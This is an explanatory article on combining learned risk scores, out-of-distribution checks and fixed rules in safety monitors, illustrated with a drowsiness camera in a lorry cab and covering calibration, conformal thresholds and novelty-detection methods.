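# Combining learned risk models, out-of-distribution detectors and simple rules in safety monitoring

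## What are the three layers, and what is each one for?

A safety monitor observes a running system and triggers a warning, a rejection or a fallback when it classifies the situation as unsafe. The system may be a machine, a person operating a machine, or an AI model whose outputs are used in a decision. Many cars have a monitor that watches the driver's face through a camera. Aviation researchers are testing monitors for software that finds the runway in a camera image, and companies that offer language models use monitors to stop harmful requests and answers.

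A safety monitor can combine three layers. A learned risk model is fitted to data and outputs a score or probability of danger. A support check tests whether the current input lies in the region that the training data covered. A deterministic rule is a condition written by people that always gives the same decision for the same measured values, such as "warn if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below ten metres". Engineers combine these layers because each tends to fail in different circumstances.

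### Alarms, fallbacks and two kinds of error

A monitor raises an alarm when it classifies the situation as unsafe, and the fallback is the response to that alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, found that most studies of monitors for learned models cover the alarm but not the fallback. For complex systems that steer by camera, the usual fallback is a handover to a human driver or an emergency stop. Neither is safe in every situation, because the driver may not have time to take over, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway creates a new danger.

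Driver monitoring narrows the choice further, because the driver's own condition is the hazard. Euro NCAP is a European programme that rates new cars for safety. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives manufacturers points for warnings and for braking and lane-keeping aids that react earlier when the driver is inattentive. It also gives points for a response to a driver who has stopped reacting, such as a function that slows the car to a safe stop.

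A miss is a dangerous case that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is a safe case that it rejects. A figure for either error means little without the other, because designers can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, a monitor that rejects every case has no misses but raises a false alarm on every safe one.

### Training data and the operational design domain

A model is fitted to a sample of data, such as a few hundred hours of video from lorry cabs. The sample comes from a data distribution, which describes which images turn up and how often. The distribution's support is, roughly, the set of images that can turn up at all. If nobody in the recordings could have worn mirrored glasses, a face behind mirrored glasses lies outside the support. An image of a sixty-year-old driver at dawn may lie inside the support but resemble only a handful of images in the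 sample. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. They have only the sample, so they must estimate where the support ends and choose how far an input can be from the known examples before they treat it as OOD.

The boundary matters because learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich (2025) warned in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if, in daily use, it keeps meeting situations that its training data barely covers.

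The operational design domain (ODD) is a different kind of boundary because people write it down in advance. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the automotive standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the conditions in which a given driving automation system is designed to operate. These include restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Guidance from the University of York adds that a self-driving vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by moving to a minimum risk condition.

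A training set can easily fail to match the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared 12,212 synthetic training images for a runway detector with the stated limits on an approaching aircraft's position and angle. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, fell inside those limits, and the researchers discarded the rest before training. It is more dangerous when the ODD includes conditions that the training data barely covers. For example, a manufacturer may state that its monitor works for every licensed driver by day and night but have almost no footage of drivers in dark glasses.

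### A camera in a lorry cab

Suppose a haulage firm mounts a near-infrared camera behind a lorry's steering wheel and connects it to a monitor with all three layers.

The learned risk model takes the last minute of video and outputs a drowsiness score between 0 and 1. Above 0.7, the monitor sounds an alarm. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of drowsiness only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. The support check reduces each image to a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. When the distance exceeds a set limit, the dashboard shows "driver monitoring unavailable". The rule sounds a buzzer when the lorry is moving at 20 km/h or more and the driver's eyes have been closed or off the road for three seconds. These figures are close to Euro NCAP's for cars, which define a long distraction as a single gaze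 away from the road of between three and four seconds and require warnings from 20 km/h.

The rule needs other software to measure where the eyes are pointing. In a modern system that software is usually a learned model too, so the rule's input may be wrong even though the rule itself is deterministic.

At four in the morning, a drowsy driver whose face resembles many in the training set is blinking slowly and yawning. The eyes are open for most of each minute and point at the road. The risk model outputs 0.85 and the alarm sounds, as it should. The support check correctly does not fire, since nothing about the image is unusual. The rule does not fire either, so it would miss this driver if it were the only layer. It can fire only once the eyes have been closed for three seconds, in which time a lorry at 80 km/h covers about 67 metres. A better rule would be hard to build from any single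 measurement. The usual eye measures, such as the share of time the eyes are closed, are associated with reduced alertness but are not a complete diagnosis of drowsiness, as Florez-Zela (2026) notes in *Beyond aggregate scores*. The main argument for a learned model is that it can weigh several weak signs together.

**A driver in unfamiliar sunglasses.** Now the same driver puts on dark wraparound glasses unlike any in the training set. The risk model still produces scores. It may output 0.2 for a driver who is nearly asleep, and that score looks the same as one based on a clear view of the eyes. Florez-Zela measured how much accuracy can drop on unfamiliar images, using six compact models that classify eyes as open or not. On new people from the image collection used for training, the models reached macro-F1 scores (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, with a maximum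 of 1) of 0.96 to 0.98. On a collection from more natural settings, they scored between 0.21 and 0.78. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because one collection marks closed eyes and the other marks blinks.

The support check is useful here because it flags the image, and the dashboard then tells the driver that the monitor is not working. If the driver is awake, this counts as a false alarm, but a minor one. The rule depends on the gaze software, which may not detect the driver's eyes behind the lenses.

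Sunglasses can also hide the facial movements a monitor needs to see, a problem the support check does not measure. Sai Sidharth D (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Facial Action Unit Detection using Twin Cycle Autoencoders for Driver Monitoring*, reports tests of a detector of small facial movements on near-infrared video from a driving simulator. With sunglasses, the detector's F1 score (which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements detected) fell from 66.9% to 39.2% for tightened eyelids and from 68.2% to 41.5% for lowered brows, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for raised mouth corners. The dataset included sessions with sunglasses, so unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation. A firm that adds sunglasses to its training images may therefore stop the support check from flagging them without making the eyes any more visible. Euro NCAP's protocol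 instead bases its requirements on how much of the light used by the camera passes through the glasses. A monitor must work through glasses that pass more than 70% of that light, while for glasses that pass less than 15%, it only has to inform the driver within ten seconds that the system is not functioning.

**A blocked camera.** Drivers who rest a hand on top of the wheel can cover the lens. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) tests for this by having testers grip the upper part of the wheel, in front of a camera in the instrument cluster, for at least ten seconds. The image becomes a dark blur, which the risk model may still turn into a worthless score. This is the easiest of the four situations for the support check, and it hardly needs sophisticated methods. Ferreira and colleagues judge traditional signal processing good at catching sensor defects and lighting changes,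 but poor at catching subtler changes in image content.

The rule's behavior is less obvious, because "eyes off the road for three seconds" doesn't specify what to do when there is no reading. The programmer has to decide that in advance. If a missing reading counts as "eyes on the road", the rule won't sound the buzzer for as long as the hand stays there. If it counts as "eyes off the road", the buzzer will sound after three seconds, even if the driver is watching the traffic carefully. The second choice is safer but more irritating.

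**An alert driver whose eyes open less widely than most** can set off a false alarm. Euro NCAP requires monitors to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, so a driver at the top of the range with half-closed eyes has the same 6-millimetre opening as a fully awake driver at the bottom. For the alert driver, the risk model outputs a high score, and the gaze software reports closed eyes, so the rule fires too. The support check probably doesn't flag the image, because the cab, the lighting and most of the face look normal, so the false alarm goes ahead. If the eyelids did stand out enough for the check to flag the image, the driver would avoid the false alarm but would have no working monitor.

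This has happened on real roads. OECD's *AI Driver Monitoring Systems Misclassify Drivers with Small Eyes as Drowsy* (2022), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records complaints from drivers of Xpeng cars and other brands whose assisted-driving systems penalised them for drowsiness or distraction. In Yicai Global's *Driver Monitoring Systems Need to Be Optimized to Detect Small Eyes*, a motoring commentator described the same problem in several makes of car, one of which blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake. An engineer at one carmaker attributed the problem to facial types that the systems did not recognise. MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* describes a driver who sometimes received more than twenty alerts on one trip. The manufacturer, Xiaomi, replied that drivers can switch the fatigue alert off. Doing so also removes the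 warning when a driver really is tired.

One remedy is to set thresholds for each driver. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) measured each driver's eyes and mouth before the journey and used the measurements to set that driver's thresholds. Accuracy rose by 2–3% over fixed thresholds, though an average over all drivers can hide a much larger gain for the few whom fixed thresholds fit worst.

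| Layer | Question it answers | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk model | How drowsy does this driver appear? | Whether the image is of a kind that the training data covered |
| Support check | Does this image resemble the training images? | Whether the driver is in danger, or whether the score is correct |
| Deterministic rule | Do the measurements show eyes off the road for three seconds? | Dangers that nobody wrote into it, and errors in the measurements |

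### Two research traditions

The rule layer comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of building systems that stay safe when parts of them fail. Engineers in this field have many names for safety monitors, including "safety bag", "safety kernel" and "guardian agent". They begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could do harm, and turn each entry into a safety property that a monitor can measure. Ferreira and colleagues, who survey both this tradition and the machine-learning one, give the example of a mobile robot in a factory. "The robot must not collide with a human" becomes a comparison between the robot's braking distance and its distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. Engineers keep these monitors simple so that they can examine them thoroughly and rely on them in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. The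 approach is hard to apply to camera images, because nobody can write "this face looks tired" as a condition on pixel values. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still lists writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge.

The support check comes from machine learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed the difficulty of showing that a neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. It identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error, described a way to measure novelty numerically, and tested it on oil pipeline monitoring. Much of the later work is called OOD detection. According to Dario and colleagues, this work has developed largely separately from work on monitors that check stated operating conditions. They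 say those monitors can miss a learned model's failures within the stated conditions, while OOD detectors often have no connection to the hazards of the whole system. In most of this research the learned model is what is being monitored, as with the runway detector. In the lorry it is part of the monitor, so the firm needs a check on the model as well as on the driver.

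## What must hold for a learned risk score to be trusted?

A learned risk model is trained on labelled examples. In the lorry, each example could be a minute of video that somebody has marked "drowsy" or "alert". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it outputs high scores for most of the drowsy minutes and low scores for most of the alert ones. The trained model can then score new minutes, and the monitor compares each score with its alarm threshold.

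### From a score to an alarm

A risk model is calibrated if a share p of the cases it scores at p are dangerous. For a drowsiness model, this means the person being monitored should be drowsy in about 200 of every 1,000 minutes scored at 0.2. A model can rank cases correctly without being calibrated, because halving every score of a calibrated model would make the scores too low but leave the order of the cases unchanged. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting cases into bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and the share of its cases that were dangerous.

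Neural networks are often poorly calibrated straight after training. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to predict from recent camera images whether a system would still be safe some frames later. One network, predicting 60 frames ahead in a simulated car race, had a calibration error of 0.07. A correction fitted on held-out data to map raw scores to observed frequencies reduced the error to 0.008. In a pole-balancing simulation, the same kind of correction reduced one network's error from 0.74 to 0.006.

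Once the score is a probability, costs determine the threshold. Let C_miss be the cost of staying silent in a dangerous case and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. At a probability of danger p, silence costs p × C_miss on average and an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FA. The alarm is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that score, the monitor raises 50 false alarms for every true one, and together they do as much harm as the one miss it prevents. The lorry's threshold of 0.7 would be right only if a miss were less than half as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe when a miss means failing to detect a driver falling asleep.

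The formula assumes that an alarm always prevents the harm. If an alarm prevents it only half the time, the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 0.04. False alarms also do more than irritate drivers for a moment, because drivers who hear too many may switch the warning off, which Xiaomi lets its customers do.

A low threshold also requires the score to be accurate at the bottom of the scale. Mao and colleagues computed statistical bounds on the calibration error that remained after correction, which averaged 0.09 for the simulated racing car and 0.06 for a small physical one. With an error of up to 0.09 either way, a danger score of 0.05 could mean any risk from zero to 14%, so we cannot tell from it whether the risk exceeds 2%.

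### Five assumptions behind the score

**The labels measure the real hazard.** Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built an alert for drivers who are about to get too close to another vehicle. They labelled a situation unsafe when a weighted distance between the two vehicles fell below a chosen limit. This label is practical because crashes are rare in recorded driving, but it means their results describe closeness rather than crashes. A close pass can be harmless, and a driver can run off an empty road without coming near another vehicle. Similarly, annotators who judge drowsiness from faces may mark a driver who is nearly asleep with open eyes as alert. The same mistake would then appear in both the training and test data, so the measured accuracy would not reveal it.

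**The past resembles the future.** *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five years of using a risk model at a children's hospital in Perth. The model estimated each child's probability of admission, and the sum of these probabilities forecast the number of beds needed that day. Without retraining, its AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen admitted child scores higher than one sent home) fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average error in the daily bed forecast rose much more, from 2.7 beds to 10.6, because the model increasingly underestimated admissions. With monthly retraining, the error averaged 2.7 beds over the five years.

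In a second hospital simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 on the training data to an average of 0.875 over the next six years, while the daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some of the increase in bed error is expected, since a model fits its own training data best. But a firm that tracked only the AUROC of its drowsiness model could keep using a threshold of 0.02 long after a score of 0.02 had stopped corresponding to a 2% risk.

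**The test set contains enough dangerous cases.** Suppose a monitor catches all 30 dangerous cases in a test set. A monitor that misses 5% of such cases would also catch all 30 about one time in five, so the result does not show that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 59 dangerous cases with no misses.

Developers often repeat the rare dangerous cases during training so that the model learns from them. Mao and colleagues, for example, resampled their data until half of it was unsafe. Raw scores from such a model are too high when danger is rarer in real use. If only 1% of real cases are dangerous, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of about 1%. Developers therefore have to correct the scores using data with the real proportion of dangerous cases.

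**Calibration holds within groups.** Suppose a model scores each of 1,000 minutes of driving at 0.2. Drivers without glasses account for 900 of those minutes and are drowsy in 144, while drivers in tinted glasses account for the other 100 and are drowsy in 56. Drivers are drowsy in 200 minutes overall, so the score is calibrated on average, but the true risk for drivers in tinted glasses is 56%.

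Groups can also lose protection because they compete for a limited number of alerts. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a hospital model that flagged the top 20% of visits and then gained laboratory results as an input. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in each of five racial groups. Freezing the original scores and adding a separate laboratory term did not prevent this, because patients with results moved above those without them. A haulage firm that reviews only its highest-scoring drivers could have the same problem after fitting better cameras to half its lorries.

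**The monitor's warnings must not change the data used to evaluate and retrain it.** A warned driver may stop for coffee and finish the trip safely. If the label is "left the lane within ten minutes", that trip counts as safe and the correct warning counts as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect for hospital alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flagged) came out about 40% too low, although the model had not changed. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained on outcomes improved by its own alerts can also underestimate the risk for people who receive no help. The concern extends to tools already in use. Family doctors in Scotland can see scores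 from an earlier version of a tool that predicts emergency admissions, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses how their response to those scores could affect the next version.

Stable calibration after deployment can be a bad sign. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved for a simplified treatment decision that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

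The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alarm at random and test the model on the people who did not receive it. Ordinary records cannot replace this test when a fixed threshold decides who gets help, because they contain no high-scoring people who went without it (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025, *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*). Withholding a working alarm from tired lorry drivers would be hard to defend, but a firm can record scores before launch with the buzzer disconnected. The alarm interferes less with testing if the label describes the driver's state just before it sounds.

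### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known miss rate even if the scores are not probabilities. For a target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Collect 199 dangerous cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Run the model on them and sort the 199 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the 10th smallest score.
4. Sound the alarm whenever a new score is at or above the threshold.

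The method requires the 199 old cases and one new dangerous case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the new case only if its score falls in the lowest ten places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10/200, or 5%. In general, with n dangerous cases and a threshold at the k-th smallest score, the chance is at most k/(n + 1). Nineteen cases are enough to guarantee a chance of at most 5% if the threshold is their lowest score. With fewer cases, the monitor can guarantee this only by sounding the alarm almost every time.

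Luo and colleagues tested a version of this method on driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. They also tried it on a robot that picks up objects, where a 5% miss rate came with false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. The guarantee does not show that the model is any good. When they replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the system raised alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

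Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so 199 frames of one sleepy driver are closer to one independent case than to 199. For this reason, Luo and colleagues took only one trajectory from each recorded scene.

The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration sets, and a firm has only one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds the expected gap between the true rate for a single set and the target when the cases are independent. For 199 cases, that gap is at most about four percentage points. The spread in this example is smaller, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

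The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular driver or group. An overall miss rate of 5% could be 3% for nine-tenths of drivers and 23% for the rest. The firm could calibrate each group separately, but each would need at least 19 dangerous cases of its own. The guarantee also depends on which cases are in the calibration set. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot monitor calibrated on successful runs, so its guarantee limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

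### When conditions change

The 5% miss rate is no longer guaranteed after conditions shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a guarantee of this kind, the permitted error rate grows by ρ if the old and new distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). With a shift of 0.1, the miss rate could therefore be as high as 15%.

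Engineers can instead give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a study of the filters used with language models, this restores the guarantee only if they know or can accurately estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. Detecting a shift also does not show how much it has reduced coverage, the share of cases in which the conformal bound holds. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

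**Adaptive conformal prediction** corrects itself as outcomes arrive and does not assume exchangeability. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used it in a monitor that predicts collisions. A neural network predicts a car's next five positions, speeds and headings from its last five. The monitor computes the safety margin by subtracting a required minimum distance, such as 0.3 metres, from the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. It raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

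The allowance comes from past errors. If the target error rate is δ, the monitor keeps a working rate δ_t and sets the allowance so that a share δ_t of past errors exceeded it. When the true margin becomes known, the monitor updates the working rate:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each excess error lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is an excess error.

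A wide allowance causes many false alarms, so the monitor also learns from situations it predicted badly. It saves them, groups similar ones and trains an extra predictor for each group. While the car is driving, the monitor uses the predictor whose group best matches the current situation. The researchers tested the design on simulated cars with faulty distance sensors and in heavier traffic than in training. In the table, recall is the share of real violations that triggered an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

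| Method (recall / precision) | Five sensor rays missing | Heavy sensor noise | Five other cars instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

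With rays missing, the adaptive method alone caught no more violations than the ordinary one. Nearly all the gain came from the extra training, after which the conditions were no longer new to the monitor. In heavy traffic, about four in ten alarms were still false, and ordinary conformal prediction reached only 64% coverage against a 90% target. The monitor also received error-free positions for the car and every obstacle, which no camera in a lorry cab can provide.

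The adaptive guarantee applies to the average over a long run. With these settings, a run of any length can have at most 21 more excess errors than the expected one in ten. That is negligible over 21,000 steps, but over 200 steps, the smaller car's longest run, it allows 41 errors instead of 20. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, the update rule also permits 23 errors in a row before the allowance becomes infinite and the monitor sounds the alarm regardless. An excess error is not always a missed collision, but a driver needs the monitor to work at the next bend, which a long-run average does not guarantee.

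Gui and colleagues proved that if the long-run average's permitted deviation from its target shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of steps, the method must keep departing from the ideal threshold even when conditions are perfectly stable. This happens because even an ideal threshold's results vary by chance, and a strict rule has to compensate for that variation. A constant γ, as in Lin's monitor, makes the rule this strict.

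Feedback may also arrive late. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, showed that when outcomes arrive τ steps after the prediction, the method behaves like τ separate sequences, each correcting itself only once every τ steps. The problem may be worse for a drowsiness monitor, because on most nights nobody finds out how sleepy the driver was.

Mao and colleagues' method uses camera images, as a driver monitor must, and adapts the network without waiting for outcomes. For each new image, it creates altered copies, for example by rotating the image or changing its contrast, and adjusts the network until its predictions for the copies are confident and agree. On 500 images from the simulated race that were unlike the training data, adaptation reduced the share of unsafe images classified as safe from 53% to 7%. For the physical car, the share fell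 from 18% to 9%. However, agreement among the copies doesn't prove that the predictions are correct, because a network can be confidently wrong about all of them.

Mao and colleagues expect wider statistical intervals to reveal unfamiliar driving situations, but they fix the width for each bin of scores in advance, using familiar data. An unfamiliar image that receives a confident score gets the same interval as a familiar one with that score, so the interval does not reveal that the image is unfamiliar.

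## How can a monitor tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new conditions works only if there are such cases. Let p_train(x) be the density of input x in the training data and p_new(x) its density in use. The average error in use is

∫ error(x) p_new(x) dx = ∫ error(x) × [p_new(x) / p_train(x)] × p_train(x) dx,

so an engineer can estimate it from old cases by counting each one p_new(x) / p_train(x) times.

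Suppose 900 of 1,000 old cases show drivers without glasses, 100 show drivers in tinted glasses, and a new fleet has equal numbers of each. To match the new fleet, each old case is weighted by its group's share of the new fleet divided by its share of the old data. Each case without glasses then counts 0.56 times, and each case with tinted glasses counts 5 times. These uneven weights make the estimate as noisy as one from about 360 equally weighted cases. If only one old case had tinted glasses, it would carry half the total weight, and the estimate would be as noisy as one from about four cases. If no old case had tinted glasses, the weight for that group would require dividing by zero. The firm could still compute a weighted average, but it would describe only drivers without glasses. The model might work on drivers in tinted glasses, but reweighting the old data could not show that. The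 monitor therefore needs a separate check on whether the training data covers inputs like the one it receives.

### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

Support checks differ mainly in how they score an input's unfamiliarity.

For the simplest check, an engineer records the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of each feature in the training data, and the monitor flags any input with a value outside these ranges. This takes little compute, and it's easy to see which feature caused the flag. However, false alarms become more common as the number of features grows. With 50 independent features, about 40% of familiar inputs would have at least one value out of range. The check also misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

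Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. It measures how far an input x lies from the training mean μ, using the covariance matrix Σ to allow for how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Take the openings of a driver's left and right eyelids, scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

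At (2, 2), both eyes are unusually wide open. At (2, −2), one is wide open and the other is nearly closed, perhaps because the software has failed to track it. Both points pass a range check that allows values from −2.58 to 2.58. But D² is 0.8/0.19 ≈ 4.2 at (2, 2) and 15.2/0.19 = 80 at (2, −2), so the distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. If the training data follows a Gaussian distribution, about 12% of it has a distance above 2.1 and practically none has a distance above 8.9.

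For images, engineers usually apply the formula to the numbers in a neural network's last layer before the output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which fits a mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. Using a single mean can be misleading. If half the training images come from daylight and half from night, the mean lies between the two groups, and an input at the mean gets a distance of zero even though there may be no training images near it.

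Nearest-neighbour distance avoids that problem because it assumes no particular shape for the data:

1. Store the feature values of every training image.
2. Measure the distance from the new image to each stored one.
3. Take the k-th smallest distance, with k set to 20, for example.
4. Flag the image if that distance exceeds the threshold.

When k is greater than 1, an input does not count as familiar just because it is close to a single stray training image. The method needs memory and search time, and its results depend on how the engineer scales the features.

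An autoencoder uses a pair of networks instead of stored examples. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds it from that list. After training on familiar images, the pair should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos points out that autoencoders also lose fine detail in familiar images, and proposes multiplying the error by a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image affects the model's prediction. Errors in the cab's upholstery would then count for less than errors around the eyes.

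The fifth method accumulates evidence over time, starting from any of these scores. It first converts the score into a conformal p-value, which is the share of held-out familiar images that score at least as high. If 4 of 100 do, the p-value is 0.04. One such value means little, because 4% of familiar images score that high too. A run of them is more telling, so Koutsoukos combines N of them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

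The product is easiest to follow at ε = 0.5, where each p-value multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Ten values of 0.04 in a row raise the total to about 9,500. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one. If the p-values are independent and uniform, M averages 1 and has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. A running sum then tracks whether M stays high:

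S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + M_(t−1) − δ).

The constant δ keeps the sum from gradually increasing on familiar inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, then resets the sum to zero.

Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a total of 9,500 from ten frames greatly overstates the evidence. Koutsoukos acknowledges that M can keep growing on familiar video and therefore limits the calculation to a short sliding window. Even then, the p-values may not be independent or uniform, and engineers have to find a workable threshold by trial. Another version of the method draws several reconstructions of one image and treats their p-values as independent. That assumption is also doubtful, because a familiar image that reconstructs badly will produce several small p-values at once.

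In a test on airport images, a combination of these methods was trained on pictures of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, with people as the unfamiliar class. It reached an AUROC of about 0.85, which means it rated a random picture of a person as more unusual than a random familiar picture about 85% of the time.

### What must be true of the data and the features

A support check treats whatever is in its training data as familiar, so that data has to represent the intended conditions and nothing else. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) accidentally trained a detector of unfamiliar documents on data that included memos, which the test counted as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC on memos was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models. A haulage firm could make the same mistake by leaving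 recordings of a covered camera in its training set, and the check might then accept a blocked lens as normal. If the firm instead leaves out drivers it means to serve, those drivers will keep seeing "driver monitoring unavailable".

The features must also differ between the training data and the unfamiliar inputs the monitor needs to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling dogs from cats didn't help with the training task, so the network's features for the two largely overlapped. A drowsiness network may likewise have learned to ignore lens tint because doing so helped with most drivers in its training data.

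Such a failure can come from the features or from the detector. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) investigated which was responsible in networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 test settings, all 15 detectors had mean AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials, which a monitor in use would not have. If such a classifier succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain the difference and a better detector could find it. If the classifier also fails, the engineer probably needs different features. The linear classifier's mean AUROC was only 0.543, so in most settings the features seem to have contained little for a detector to find. Some of the groups may not have differed much to begin with, because the researchers divided the materials by simple rules, such as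 cubic crystals against all others.

Retraining the risk model can also make a support check that uses its features work less well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training methods. Many detectors that worked after standard training did worse after other training methods, and a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it. A firm that updates its drowsiness model therefore has to retest the support check, even if the check's code is unchanged.

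### Why only the false-alarm rate comes with a guarantee

Conformal calibration can limit a support check's false alarms the same way it limits a risk model's misses. If the 199 calibration cases are held-out familiar images and the threshold is their tenth-highest score, the check has at most a 5% chance of flagging a new familiar image that is exchangeable with them.

The detection rate can't be calculated this way because it depends on images that nobody has collected. Whatever region of feature space the check accepts, some kind of unfamiliar image could lie entirely inside it, and the check would miss every image of that kind. A check that flags 5% of images at random satisfies the false-alarm guarantee but detects only 5% of unfamiliar images.

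Results vary widely in practice. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a classifier trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, then reported the best detector for each collection of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Share wrongly accepted by the best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
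| Textures | 21.2% |
| Various species | 40.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

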